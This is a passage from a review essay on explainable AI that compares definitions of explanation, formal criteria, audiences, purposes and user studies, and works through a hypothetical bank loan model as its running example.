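| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: details or reasons to make its functioning clear | Unclear, since the wording could refer to the aim or the result |
| Leue and colleagues: contributes to understanding | Yes, if the explanation caused the improvement |

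If the results go against the first definition, a researcher could still defend it by saying that the 30 people were not typical applicants. To prevent this, the researcher has to specify who counts as representative before the trial begins. A tiny improvement would satisfy "contributes to", so a researcher who uses that phrase should also state in advance how large an improvement would count.

### Separating the explainer from the system it explains

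Leue and colleagues also distinguish the system that gives the explanation from the system being explained, and give each its own context. In their example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. Here the app gives the explanation and the coffee machine is the system being explained, and Bob reads the message in a different situation from the one it describes.

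They present the separation of the two systems as a change from all existing definitions, although Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed another system or a person to do the explaining. The separate contexts are the more useful addition. Suppose the bank's model refuses an application in March, the model is retrained in April, and a separate program writes to the applicant in May. If the program uses the new model, its explanation may be correct for that model but not for the decision made in March. Recording both contexts lets the researcher identify which version of the model the explanation has to match. It also helps to locate a failure, since the explainer can be bad even when the model is clear.

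In a revised definition, Leue and colleagues require an explanation to be "provably correct" and to contribute "measurably" to understanding. The second requirement is helpful, but the first is harder to meet with a learned black box. They have in mind systems that engineers design from explicit models, from which a program can deduce its explanations. The bank could prove a simple counterfactual by changing one number and running the loan model again. Proving that the debt ratio was the main reason for the refusal would be much harder, because different methods of measuring each input's influence can give different answers.

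Including correctness in the definition of "explanation" also makes errors harder to report. A false explanation becomes a contradiction in terms, so a researcher who finds that 20 of 100 explanations were wrong has to find another name for the 20. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that the added qualities are not strictly necessary for something to be an explanation. They support adding them with two imagined traffic scenarios, which illustrate why a driver would want correct information but don't test the definition on anyone.

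### The template filled in for the loan model

The bank sends the applicant with the 0.45 debt ratio this explanation: "The model would have approved your application if your debt-to-income ratio had been 0.38 and everything else had stayed the same." Months later, an auditor reviewing the refusal finds the same sentence in the file.

| Part of the definition | Refused applicant | Bank auditor |
|---|---|---|
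| System explained | The loan model on the day of the refusal | The loan model on the day of the refusal |
| Thing explained | Why the model refused this application | Why the model refused this application |
| Means of explaining | A program that reruns the model with changed inputs | The same program |
| Addressee | Applicants with no training in finance or statistics | Auditors who know lending rules and basic statistics |
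| Context | A letter read at home, with nobody to ask | Two days, with access to the bank's records |
| Goal | Decide what to change before applying again | Check that the bank's stated reasons match the factors the model used |
| Evidence of failure | The applicant picks a change that would not have led to approval | The auditor cannot tell whether other inputs contributed |

The explanation could succeed for the applicant, who learns of one change that would have worked and can start paying off debt. It is also true and easy to understand, but it fails for the auditor, who needs to know all the factors that contributed to the decision. A lower debt ratio would have reversed the decision, but two more years in the job might have done so too, and the explanation does not show whether the model gave any weight to time in the job.

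Conversely, a table of SHAP values, with a note on the comparison group used to calculate them, might give the auditor a useful start but leave the applicant with no idea what to do.

After filling in the blanks, the researcher can write a definition that a trial could contradict: "The model's refusals are explainable to applicants without financial training, for the purpose of deciding what to change, if at least 80 of 100 such applicants who read the letter at home can pick, from four options, the change that would have led to approval." The figure of 80 is a judgement about what is good enough, which somebody has to defend. But a result of 60 would count against the claim, which could not happen if the definition only mentioned clarity.

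### Attempts at formal criteria

Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a logical notation that Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler developed in 2022. Let M be the addressee's model of how the system behaves, B their beliefs about the present situation, and T the thing they want explained. At first, T does not follow from M and B. An explanation X is whatever they need to add so that it does:

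M, B + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left. Our applicant believes that the bank refuses people who miss payments (M) and that they have never missed one (B), so the refusal (T) makes no sense to them. If X is the information that the model refuses people like them whenever their debt ratio is above 0.38, the refusal follows. Sometimes X has to replace a belief instead of adding one, for example if the applicant forgot about a car loan and thought their ratio was 0.30. The notation then uses ⊕ in place of the plus sign.

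This formula makes precise how an explanation depends on its addressee, since the same X can fill a gap in one person's beliefs but not in another's. But it does not require X to be true. "The bank refuses everyone born on a Tuesday" would satisfy the formula for an applicant born on a Tuesday, even if the bank has no such rule. The framework relies on the explainer to draw X from an accurate model of its own. It also assumes that people notice everything that follows from their beliefs, which real applicants do not.

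Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, offer a looser formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". Transparency here is information about the model that a person can see, and it becomes an explanation only when someone reasons about it with suitable background knowledge. For example, a person who knows how to read a small decision tree can work out why it refused an applicant. Sokol and Flach cite research by Bell and colleagues in which lay people misread such a tree by assuming that the question at the top was the most important. The tree was equally transparent to everyone, but these readers lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Nobody can calculate a score from this formula, so it is better understood as a list of things that can go wrong.

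#### The December 2025 test for inherent explainability

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for whether an entire model is explainable. It defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if there is an explanation that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience can understand, and achieves its purpose.

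To explain a whole model, the researcher draws it as a graph, with points for operations and arrows for the data flowing between them. The researcher then divides the graph into parts and gives each part a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. For example, the hypothesis might be that one part of a medical model produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. If that part calculates β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive, the evidence can be a short derivation. The slope of the curve is 2β₁(age − 50), which is negative below age 50, zero at 50 and positive above it. Where the mathematics is too difficult, the researcher can remove or alter the part and see how the output changes.

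Merry and colleagues require an explanation of every part of the model, which they call structural coverage. They also require compositional coverage, which means a hypothesis and evidence for each combination of parts, up to the level of the whole model. For example, if one part calculates a risk from age and another from blood pressure, explaining each part separately doesn't show whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. By their standard, a table of SHAP values is not an explanation on its own, because it contains no claim about what the model does. It can serve as evidence for a claim, such as "a higher debt ratio never helps an applicant".

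They applied the test to PREDICT, a model that estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and is used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. They wrote 12 hypotheses for its 12 inputs, four for groups of inputs, such as demographics and treatment, and one for the whole model. One hypothesis is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. The exercise shows that the procedure can be carried out on a real model of moderate size. It does not establish that PREDICT is explainable to the doctors who use it or to their patients, because the intended audience was academics with experience of predictive models.

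The test is difficult to apply to a regression with 10,000 inputs. A researcher can state what each input contributes and truthfully add that the model sums these contributions. Merry and colleagues accept this explanation as formally valid but consider it empty, because it would not help most audiences understand anything. The verdict therefore depends on the earlier condition that an audience can understand and use the explanation, and the graph alone is not enough. Their formal definition says that a model is inherently explainable if and only if a complete explanation of this kind exists, but elsewhere they say that a model could fail the criterion and still be explainable. The second, weaker claim is safer, because failing to find an explanation does not prove that there isn't one.

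Their argument about dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, needs similar care. Even a small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and so 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible subsets of connections. They conclude that searching for the meaningful parts is hopeless. But a regression with 336 inputs has just as many connections and subsets, and nobody needs to search through them because the parts are obvious. The network is harder because its layout doesn't show where to look, but a better method than blind search might still find meaningful parts.

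#### The requirements-based definition of February 2026

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, take a different approach. They posted the paper in February 2026 but seem to have written it years earlier, since they treat DARPA's programme as current. They offer three dimensions for describing what kind of explanation an application needs:

- Source is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation comes from observing the system from outside.
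- Depth is how far back the explanation goes. It can describe how the model used its inputs, or also how the training data led to the model.
- Scope is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches people about the model more generally.

The bank might need to give the applicant only a justification that describes how the model used the inputs. An auditor who found a pattern of wrong refusals would want an introspective explanation that traced the pattern back to the training data, to learn where else the model was likely to make the same mistake.

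These dimensions help a researcher specify an explanation but do not provide a criterion for judging whether it succeeds. Sheh and Monteath point out that any program on an ordinary computer could give an "introspective" explanation by printing the contents of its memory at every step, which would be useless for all but trivial problems. To rule out such an answer, the bank would still need to state who the explanation is for and what it is meant to achieve.

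### Whether an explanation has to be true of the model

Every definition that depends on understanding raises the question of whether a false explanation can produce understanding. Philosophers disagree about how far explanation depends on people. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) compares five modern families of theories of explanation and finds that all but one treat explaining as pragmatic, meaning that it depends on the people and circumstances involved. The exception is causal realism, which holds that an explanation describes real causes, regardless of who is listening.

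Sheh and Monteath argue that explanations do not have to be true for every use. When a service robot surprises its user, an explanation the user will accept may be better than the real one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour in situations the user is likely to see. They add that people already accept plausible explanations from one another, since much human decision-making is not conscious. However, they think that investigating accidents or checking compliance requires the system's true reasons.

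Sokol and Flach take the milder position that an explanation can be somewhat less truthful without harming understanding. They give the example of an underground railway map, which misrepresents distances and directions but still helps passengers find their way.

The map shows why an explanation can be simplified, but it doesn't justify a false one. It correctly shows what a passenger needs to know, which is the order of stations and where to change trains. Someone who used it to decide whether to walk between two stations could make a bad mistake. Likewise, if the bank tells our applicant that missed payments were the problem when the model relied on the debt ratio, the applicant may feel fully informed and spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

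Bohlender and Köhl would say that this applicant never understood the refusal. By their definition, information cannot be false, although its representation can misrepresent. On this view, a definition based on understanding already requires truth. A study should still state accuracy as a separate condition, because participants may give the expected answer after reading a false explanation, and the researcher would then record a success. Checking the explanation against the model requires separate tests without participants.

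The accuracy condition should also specify which claims have to be true. Sheh and Monteath write of a single true explanation that matches the decision process, but add that it is true at a particular level of abstraction. A printout of a network's numbers and a correct statement about the debt ratio can both be true of the same decision. When explaining the decision to the applicant, the bank has to be right about which changes would have led to approval and can leave out the rest. Merry and colleagues also distinguish accuracy about the model from accuracy about the world. An explanation can correctly describe how a model uses years in job even if years in job does not predict who repays a loan.

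### One message or a dialogue

The definitions so far mostly describe an explanation as something one party gives another. Sokol and Flach, drawing on Tim Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things to each other, object that explaining is normally a two-way process in which people ask follow-up questions, say what they did not follow, and challenge what they hear. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) similarly describes both partners as active, with each monitoring the other and the explainer adjusting the help accordingly.

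The best reason for a dialogue is that the explainer usually does not know what the other person knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that an explanation can be judged only relative to what the receiver knows. In its example, the value of Alice's answer to Bob depends on whether he already knew that she had been in Rome. The bank has no such information about its applicants, so a letter written for a typical applicant will tell some of them what they already know and be too hard for others to follow. If applicants could ask questions, the bank would learn what they still needed to know.

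Sokol and Flach say a good interactive system would let people keep asking questions until they were satisfied, act on their feedback or explain why it could not, let them undo a request, and change the explanation in small steps so that they could see the effect of each piece of feedback. They acknowledge that most explanation methods still produce a single output. They argue largely from how humans explain things to each other, which is a good reason to build such systems but does not show that they work better than a well-written letter.

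If 100 applicants have 100 different conversations with a system, researchers have no single explanation to evaluate. They can instead treat the whole conversation as the explanation and the system as the means of explaining. They can then test whether applicants understand the refusal after, say, ten minutes with the system, and check the transcripts for false statements. Leue and colleagues' wording suits this approach because each reply can contribute something without having to answer the whole question by itself.

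Dialogue can also serve as a test. Sokol and Flach suggest having the machine question the person to find out what they have understood. Having to explain something also helps people discover that they understand it less well than they thought. Testing and explaining could interfere with each other, though, because an applicant may work out the answer from the questions. A study that combined them would need a comparison group that received the questions without the explanation.

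### Whether anyone can certify a relative property

If explainability depends on the audience, a company might claim that its model is explainable to somebody, and a regulator could not disprove it. Merry and colleagues take this worry seriously and point out that no auditor can apply the "know it when you see it" standard that Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised.

A property can depend on people and circumstances and still be certified. Regulators approve a medicine for a particular disease and group of patients, and naming them doesn't make the approval less objective. Köhl and colleagues, whose definition of explainability is relational, aimed in the long term for a standardised certification process. Bohlender and Köhl expected each field to develop requirements for what has to be explainable to whom. Once lending had such requirements, people could call a loan model simply "explainable" and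 everyone would know which requirements they meant.

Merry and colleagues reply similarly, with a comparison to scientific peer review. Different fields accept different kinds of evidence, but each field's standards are stable enough to apply consistently. Merry and colleagues would count a claim about a model as verifiable if the intended audience accepts some method of checking it as adequate.

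This leaves a loophole, because applicants might accept weak evidence, such as an official-looking chart that has little to do with the model. One way to close it is to separate the hypothesis from the evidence. In Merry and colleagues' medical comparison, a patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist checks the trials behind it. A certificate for the loan model could likewise name two audiences: applicants, who must understand the explanation, and independent specialists, who must confirm that it is true.

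The choice of audience remains the easiest part to abuse. A bank that tested its explanations only on its own data scientists could meet the formal requirements without learning whether applicants understand them. A certificate is worth little unless someone other than the bank chooses the audience and the goal, and the certificate names the model version the bank tested.

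## Stating who the explanation is for and what it is for

Researchers often write about "users" without saying who they are or what they want. Published lists of audiences and purposes can help researchers be more specific. But these lists often record what researchers believe people want, and there is less evidence about what people actually want.

### Groups of people

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, divide the people with a stake in an AI system into five classes. Developers build the system, deployers put it into service, users work with its outputs, affected parties are subject to the resulting decisions, and regulators set the rules. At the bank, these would be the data scientists, the management, the loan officers, the applicants and the financial regulator.

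In this scheme the "users" are loan officers, but other authors would also count the applicants as users. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) divides users into domain experts, non-experts and "stakeholders", defined as people and organisations, such as banks, that deploy AI without being experts in it. A study that reports what "users" or "stakeholders" want therefore has to define those terms.

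Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, give a similar list of five groups but consider it too coarse. For example, a doctor learning to use a risk-assessment system wants an overview of it, but when treating a patient wants the reasons for that patient's score. The paper describes a finer scheme by Suresh and colleagues, which characterises people by their knowledge and aims. Knowledge can be formal, practical or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. Aims range from long-term goals, such as building trust, to specific tasks, such as detecting a mistake.

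Unlike the label "non-expert", this scheme shows that our refused applicant, who may know nothing about machine learning, knows their own finances better than anyone at the bank. If the file wrongly records a missed payment, the applicant is the person most likely to spot the error, provided that the explanation mentions missed payments.

### Purposes

Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, give four reasons for explaining an AI system: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it and to discover something new. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, for example, might want to justify a refusal by showing that it rested on acceptable grounds, or to control the system by noticing faults before they do much harm. Developers might want to improve the system by finding out why it made a mistake. The bank might also discover something about borrowers that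 it did not know.

The value of explanations for discovery is disputed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes supporters who hope that explanations of medical AI will reveal real but unknown biomedical relationships. Opponents reply that reasoning from mechanisms alone is highly fallible and that trial results sometimes contradict it entirely.

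CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European research centre on regulation, takes the purposes of explanation from European Union law. The five it finds are letting people contest decisions, correcting imbalances of information, controlling a system's performance, evaluating algorithmic decisions, and making public administration transparent; they do not include persuading people to accept a system.

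Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that call XAI indispensable for meeting some need, and extracted 29 such needs, which they call desiderata. Acceptance is on the list, as something deployers and regulators want. Developers, for example, want to find and fix bugs, and affected parties want fairness. But few of the publications test whether XAI can meet the need. Where a publication did not say who had the need, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. The list is a good source of hypotheses about what people want, but a researcher can't cite it as proof of what applicants want.

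Langer and colleagues also separate two ways of satisfying a desideratum. The substantial facet concerns whether the system has the desired property, and the epistemic facet concerns whether the person can judge whether it does. Suppose an explanation shows an applicant that the bank's model penalises people who took time off to look after children. The applicant can now judge the model's fairness better, but the model is as unfair as before. A study of the epistemic facet could test whether people can tell a fair model from an unfair one, while a study of the substantial facet would have to check whether the bank's decisions became fairer.

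### Starting from users' questions

A researcher can find out what people ask instead of deducing their needs from their role. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) worked out which questions each existing post-hoc method could answer, drawing on questions that Lim and Dey had earlier collected from the public. They added questions about a system's data, performance and output, which made nine categories. They then showed the list to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, asked how such questions came up in their products, and added the missing ones. The resulting question bank has more than 50 questions.

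The table applies the nine categories to the loan model.

| Category | A question about the loan model | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide in general? | A surrogate tree, or a ranking of the inputs by overall weight |
| Why | Why did the model refuse me? | A feature attribution |
| Why not | Why did it not approve me, when it approved my neighbour? | A comparison with a similar applicant whom it approved |
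| How to be that | What would have to change for it to approve me? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could my debts rise before I lost an approval? | A rule giving the limits within which the output stays the same |
| What if | What would it do if I paid off my car loan? | Running the model again with the new debt ratio |
| Performance | How many of the people it approves fail to repay? | The model's record |
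| Data | Whose past loans did it learn from? | A description of the training data |
| Output | Can a loan officer overrule it? | A description of how the bank uses the output |

Liao and Varshney describe later work that made the question bank the basis of a design method. The designer first finds out which questions matter most to the people concerned, then picks an explanation technique. This prevents mismatches such as giving SHAP values to an applicant who asked what to change.

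The question bank is limited as evidence about users. Liao and colleagues built the first version around questions that existing algorithms could answer, and designers then extended it by describing their users' questions. The designers all worked for one company, and all but two were in the United States.

People also can't ask about a problem they don't suspect. An applicant who doesn't know that the bank has recorded a missed payment by mistake will probably ask how to get approved, not whether the bank's records are right. A method by Eiband and colleagues, which Liao and Varshney recommend as a complement, may help. The researcher compares how the user currently understands the system with how experts think the user should understand it, and the differences show what needs explaining. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) mentions that data scientists who find it hard to discuss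 explanation techniques with lay people can instead ask them what they want to achieve.

### Researchers as stand-ins for users

Many researchers skip specifying an explanation's audience and purpose, and rely on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. The title comes from a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for people like themselves. Liao and colleagues make the same complaint. A standard method might show that sneezing and headache contributed to a prediction of flu, but a doctor already knows these are symptoms and may learn nothing useful.

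Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Most of the explanations in use served engineers who were debugging their own models, and few reached the people the models affected. Developers' intuition is a reasonable place to start when the explanations are for developers, but problems arise when someone presents a debugging tool's output to loan applicants.

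*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyses interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines. A sample of sixteen is too small to show how common these views are, but the difference is what Miller and colleagues would predict.

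In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI judged a robot's explanations, some given in words and some only in numbers. Both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers, though to different degrees and for different reasons. Both also found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended. A researcher's own reaction to an explanation may therefore be a poor guide even to how other experts will use it.

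### Inattentive and deferential users

An explanation can help people catch errors only if they read and weigh it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. An AI system advised each person on 12 images and was right about 10. Some participants saw only the system's prediction and confidence. Others also saw highlighted areas of the image, similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model.

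When the AI was right, the written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. So the explanations made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was correct.

Other results suggest that participants were not weighing the reasons. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over the highlighted areas and similar images was more noticeable among low-rated explanations. Participants who judged the advice by its reasons should have gained least from bad ones.

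Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who benefited from the AI's help and were less affected by its mistakes. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author concludes that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. But the physicians had a different and harder task, naming the skin condition in their own words, so expertise may not account for the whole difference.

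Medical training does not guarantee that users will recognise wrong AI advice either. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. Medical researchers call this kind of problem the "white box paradox". *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes how a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create undeserved trust in the system.

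People sometimes think about the explanations they read. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of lay people reading radiology reports, participants and the AI both got some tasks wrong. Participants then switched to the right answer when they saw the explanation for the AI's wrong one. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats deference to AI as dependent on the person and the task. A researcher can't assume either that loan officers will scrutinise explanations or that they will ignore them, and needs to include some wrong recommendations in the trial to find out.

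### Decisions that involve other people

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, each participant judged the images alone, whereas someone reading an explanation at a bank or a hospital usually has colleagues to consult and a superior to answer to.

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems, which varied in eight ways. Agreement among the clinical team raised trust about as much as explainability did, with effects of 0.64 and 0.63. A trial that leaves out colleagues would miss this influence. However, the participants were reading descriptions, and real colleagues might have more or less influence than imaginary ones.

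Explanations can also come from colleagues. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, describes a proposal called Social Transparency, which adds information about the organisation to explanations of AI advice. At the bank, a loan officer might see that two colleagues had overruled the model on similar applications, and why. That could be more useful than a feature attribution, but it would also spread a colleague's mistake.

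Responsibility also affects what people want from an explanation. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, start from the fact that physicians are legally as well as professionally responsible for their patients' outcomes. A physician might therefore want an explanation to put on file in case of a lawsuit, which is a different purpose from checking the diagnosis. Mingels and Penders found that clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. A better explanation may change nothing for a loan officer in that position, because the officer has no safe way to act on a mistake.

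The assumption of a lone decision-maker is fairly realistic for an applicant reading a refusal letter at home but unrealistic for a hospital ward.

### Differences between groups and cultures

Doctors and patients may want different explanations of the same diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a clinical scenario study in which physicians and patient proxies both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. But the proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations. This may be because physicians can check a mechanism against medical knowledge, while patients want to know what might have made a difference.

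The result supports asking each group separately, but it doesn't justify giving patients only counterfactuals, because the people standing in for patients also valued the other kinds of explanation. Satisfaction doesn't show that anyone understood the diagnosis, and people imagining an illness may react differently from frightened patients.

Culture may also matter. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) draws on psychological findings that people in many Western countries tend to explain behaviour by what is in a person's mind, while people in many other countries give more weight to circumstances and social norms. Peters and Carman reviewed more than 200 XAI user studies and found that most sampled only Western populations, did not consider these differences, and still drew conclusions about people in general. Most of the roughly 30 literature reviews they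 checked did not mention the problem.

Their review shows that researchers have generalised too far, but not that people elsewhere need different explanations of AI systems. The psychological findings mostly concern how people explain each other's behaviour, and a refused applicant in any country may want to know what to change. A cautious researcher would name the population studied and claim nothing about others until someone has tested them.

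People's needs look alike when described very generally. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviews 58 studies and groups what end users need from explanations under format, completeness, accuracy and currency, meaning that the information is up to date. These categories come from an older model of information quality and are not specific to explanations of AI. They still have to be defined for each audience, because what counts as complete for an applicant differs from what counts as complete for an auditor.

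### When people do not want an explanation

In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of the physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. But a busy person may value explanations in principle and still rarely open one. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they looked at the explanation only when the AI's risk rating differed from their own.

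This is a sensible way to save time, but nobody opens the explanation when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. Those are the cases where readers of radiology reports benefited from seeing one.

Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that the need for an explanation also depends on the decision. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when a system allocates beds than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that staff could confuse with another lung disease. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff because they were still learning. If Xu is right that beginners are easier to mislead, explanations may also be most likely to harm the people who need them most.

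People may care more about other things than explainability. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. The professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, but still consistently asked for explanations as a supporting tool.

Ríos-Díaz's results seem to contradict that ranking, because explainability had a much larger effect on trust than a system's stated accuracy (0.63 compared with 0.10). But Cadena-Yanez and colleagues asked people what mattered to them, while Ríos-Díaz inferred it from changes in participants' ratings, and people often misjudge what influences them. Stated accuracy is also not the same as clinical validation, and the size of its effect depends on how much accuracy varied between the descriptions. Neither result shows how often a clinician would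 choose to read an explanation at work.

A study can find out whether people want an explanation by letting them decline one. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes an evaluation of explanations for automated rooms and offices. In each of six scenes, some of which involved time pressure, participants saw a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and a "no explanation" option. The bank could similarly show an explanation only when an officer presses a button, and record which officers press it and for which applications.

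### Explanations that serve their provider

The purposes on the lists can conflict. Suppose our applicant has worked for the same firm for 12 years, but the firm changed its name after a merger, so the bank's records show zero years in the current job. The model would have approved the application if the record had been correct, or if the debt ratio had been 0.38.

A bank might refuse a loan after mistakenly recording one of the applicant's values as zero. If it wants the applicant to accept the refusal, it can send a letter that mentions only the debt ratio. The letter would be true and sound reasonable, but the applicant would never learn about the mistake. If the bank wants to expose errors, it can list the values it used, including the zero, and the applicant will see at once that something is wrong. A researcher measuring acceptance would count a fall in complaints as a success, while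 one measuring error detection would hope for more complaints from people with a good case. They could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same trial about which letter was better.

The bank writes the letter, so it also chooses between these purposes. Much XAI research assumes that whoever supplies an explanation wants the recipient to understand the decision. This assumption is safe enough when developers explain a model to themselves, and often when a hospital explains one to its doctors, but it is less safe when a company explains a refusal to someone who might challenge it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an employer that explains its decisions to rejected job applicants, which demonstrates a commitment to fairness and earns their trust. Such explanations could also earn trust for an employer that is unfair.

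This can go wrong even when the provider is honest. CERRE reports that transparency rules under the EU's data protection law have sometimes become a formality, with little regard for how people take in information. A company can comply with such a rule by sending a letter that nobody finds useful.

To guard against the provider's interests, a researcher could give participants a set of applications, some with false records, and count how many errors they notice with each kind of letter. An explanation written only to reassure people would do badly on this test, even if participants rated it highly.

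### Krishnan's argument against requiring explanations

Once researchers have stated what an explanation is for, they can ask whether an explanation is the best way to achieve that purpose. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that often it is not. She objects that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also points out that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. When they describe the problem as a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook other solutions.

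The bank could justify its use of the model by testing how well the model predicts repayment on loans that were not in its training data. To look for discrimination, the bank could compare refusal rates and errors between groups of applicants, and examine the training data. Neither task requires anyone to follow the model's calculations, and a post-hoc explanation of a single refusal would do little for either.

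Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) favour interpretability but accept that some systems, such as postcode sorters and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested the problem thoroughly. They want explanations where nobody can fully specify in advance what the system should do.

This is also a good reply to Krishnan. A test finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. Comparing refusal rates between men and women would not reveal that the model treats the staff of merged firms as new employees. An explanation that listed years in job might. The reply is incomplete because the explanation could also omit the fault, and a test can measure the fault better once someone suspects it.

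Another difficulty is that a physician who disagrees with an accurate black box knows how often it is right overall, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. The HIV clinician wanted an explanation in this situation. Someone who agrees with Krishnan could reply that the physician should order another test or ask a colleague. Xu and colleagues' results give this reply some support, because lay people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with an explanation.

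Krishnan's argument is weakest when a person wants to know something about the decision itself. An applicant can't learn what to change from the model's accuracy record. The bank could provide an online calculator that reruns the model with different figures, but Liao and colleagues would count this as an explanation because it answers "What if" questions. Much therefore depends on how broadly one defines "explanation". Legal rights to reasons, or to contest a decision, are also hard to satisfy with statistics about other people.

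Krishnan's argument is a reason to add a comparison group to many studies. A researcher testing whether explanations help loan officers catch mistaken refusals could give some officers explanations, some no help, and some a different kind of help that costs about the same, such as a second officer's opinion. If the officers with a second opinion catch more mistakes than those with explanations, the bank should spend its money on second opinions, even if explanations also work.

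## Measuring the explanation without human participants

Some claims about an explanation concern only the model. For example, researchers can check whether a counterfactual is true by rerunning the loan model, but not by asking applicants. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue that people can even interfere with such a check. Suppose a model labels a photograph as a car partly because it shows a road. People asked to mark the important part of the photograph would probably draw a box around the car, so an explanation that correctly highlighted the road would score badly against their answer.

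Measures that do not involve human participants still rely on assumptions about people, for example that a shorter explanation is clearer. Those assumptions cannot be tested with the measures themselves.

### Twelve properties of explanation quality

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorts the measures used in 361 papers under twelve properties. The table applies these properties to the bank's explanations.

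| Property | Question about the explanation | A measure that needs no participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? | Deletion and insertion tests |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Do identical applications get identical explanations? | Comparing explanations of two models that always give the same outputs |
| Continuity | Do similar applications get similar explanations? | Stability under small input changes |
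| Contrastivity | Does it separate a refusal from an approval? | Comparing explanations for different outputs |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use ideas that people recognise? | Checking that each feature stands for one familiar concept |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Size or sparsity |
| Composition | Is its format clear? | Comparing generated text or images with real ones |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate probabilities? | Checking its uncertainty estimates against results |
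| Context | Does it suit the person's needs? | Estimating how hard a suggested change would be |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Agreement with experts' answers or with other methods |
| Controllability | Can the person correct or adjust it? | Measuring the improvement after feedback |

Correctness and coherence are easy to confuse. Nauta and colleagues use a well-known example of a bad classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct, but it scores poorly on coherence because people expect the animal to matter.

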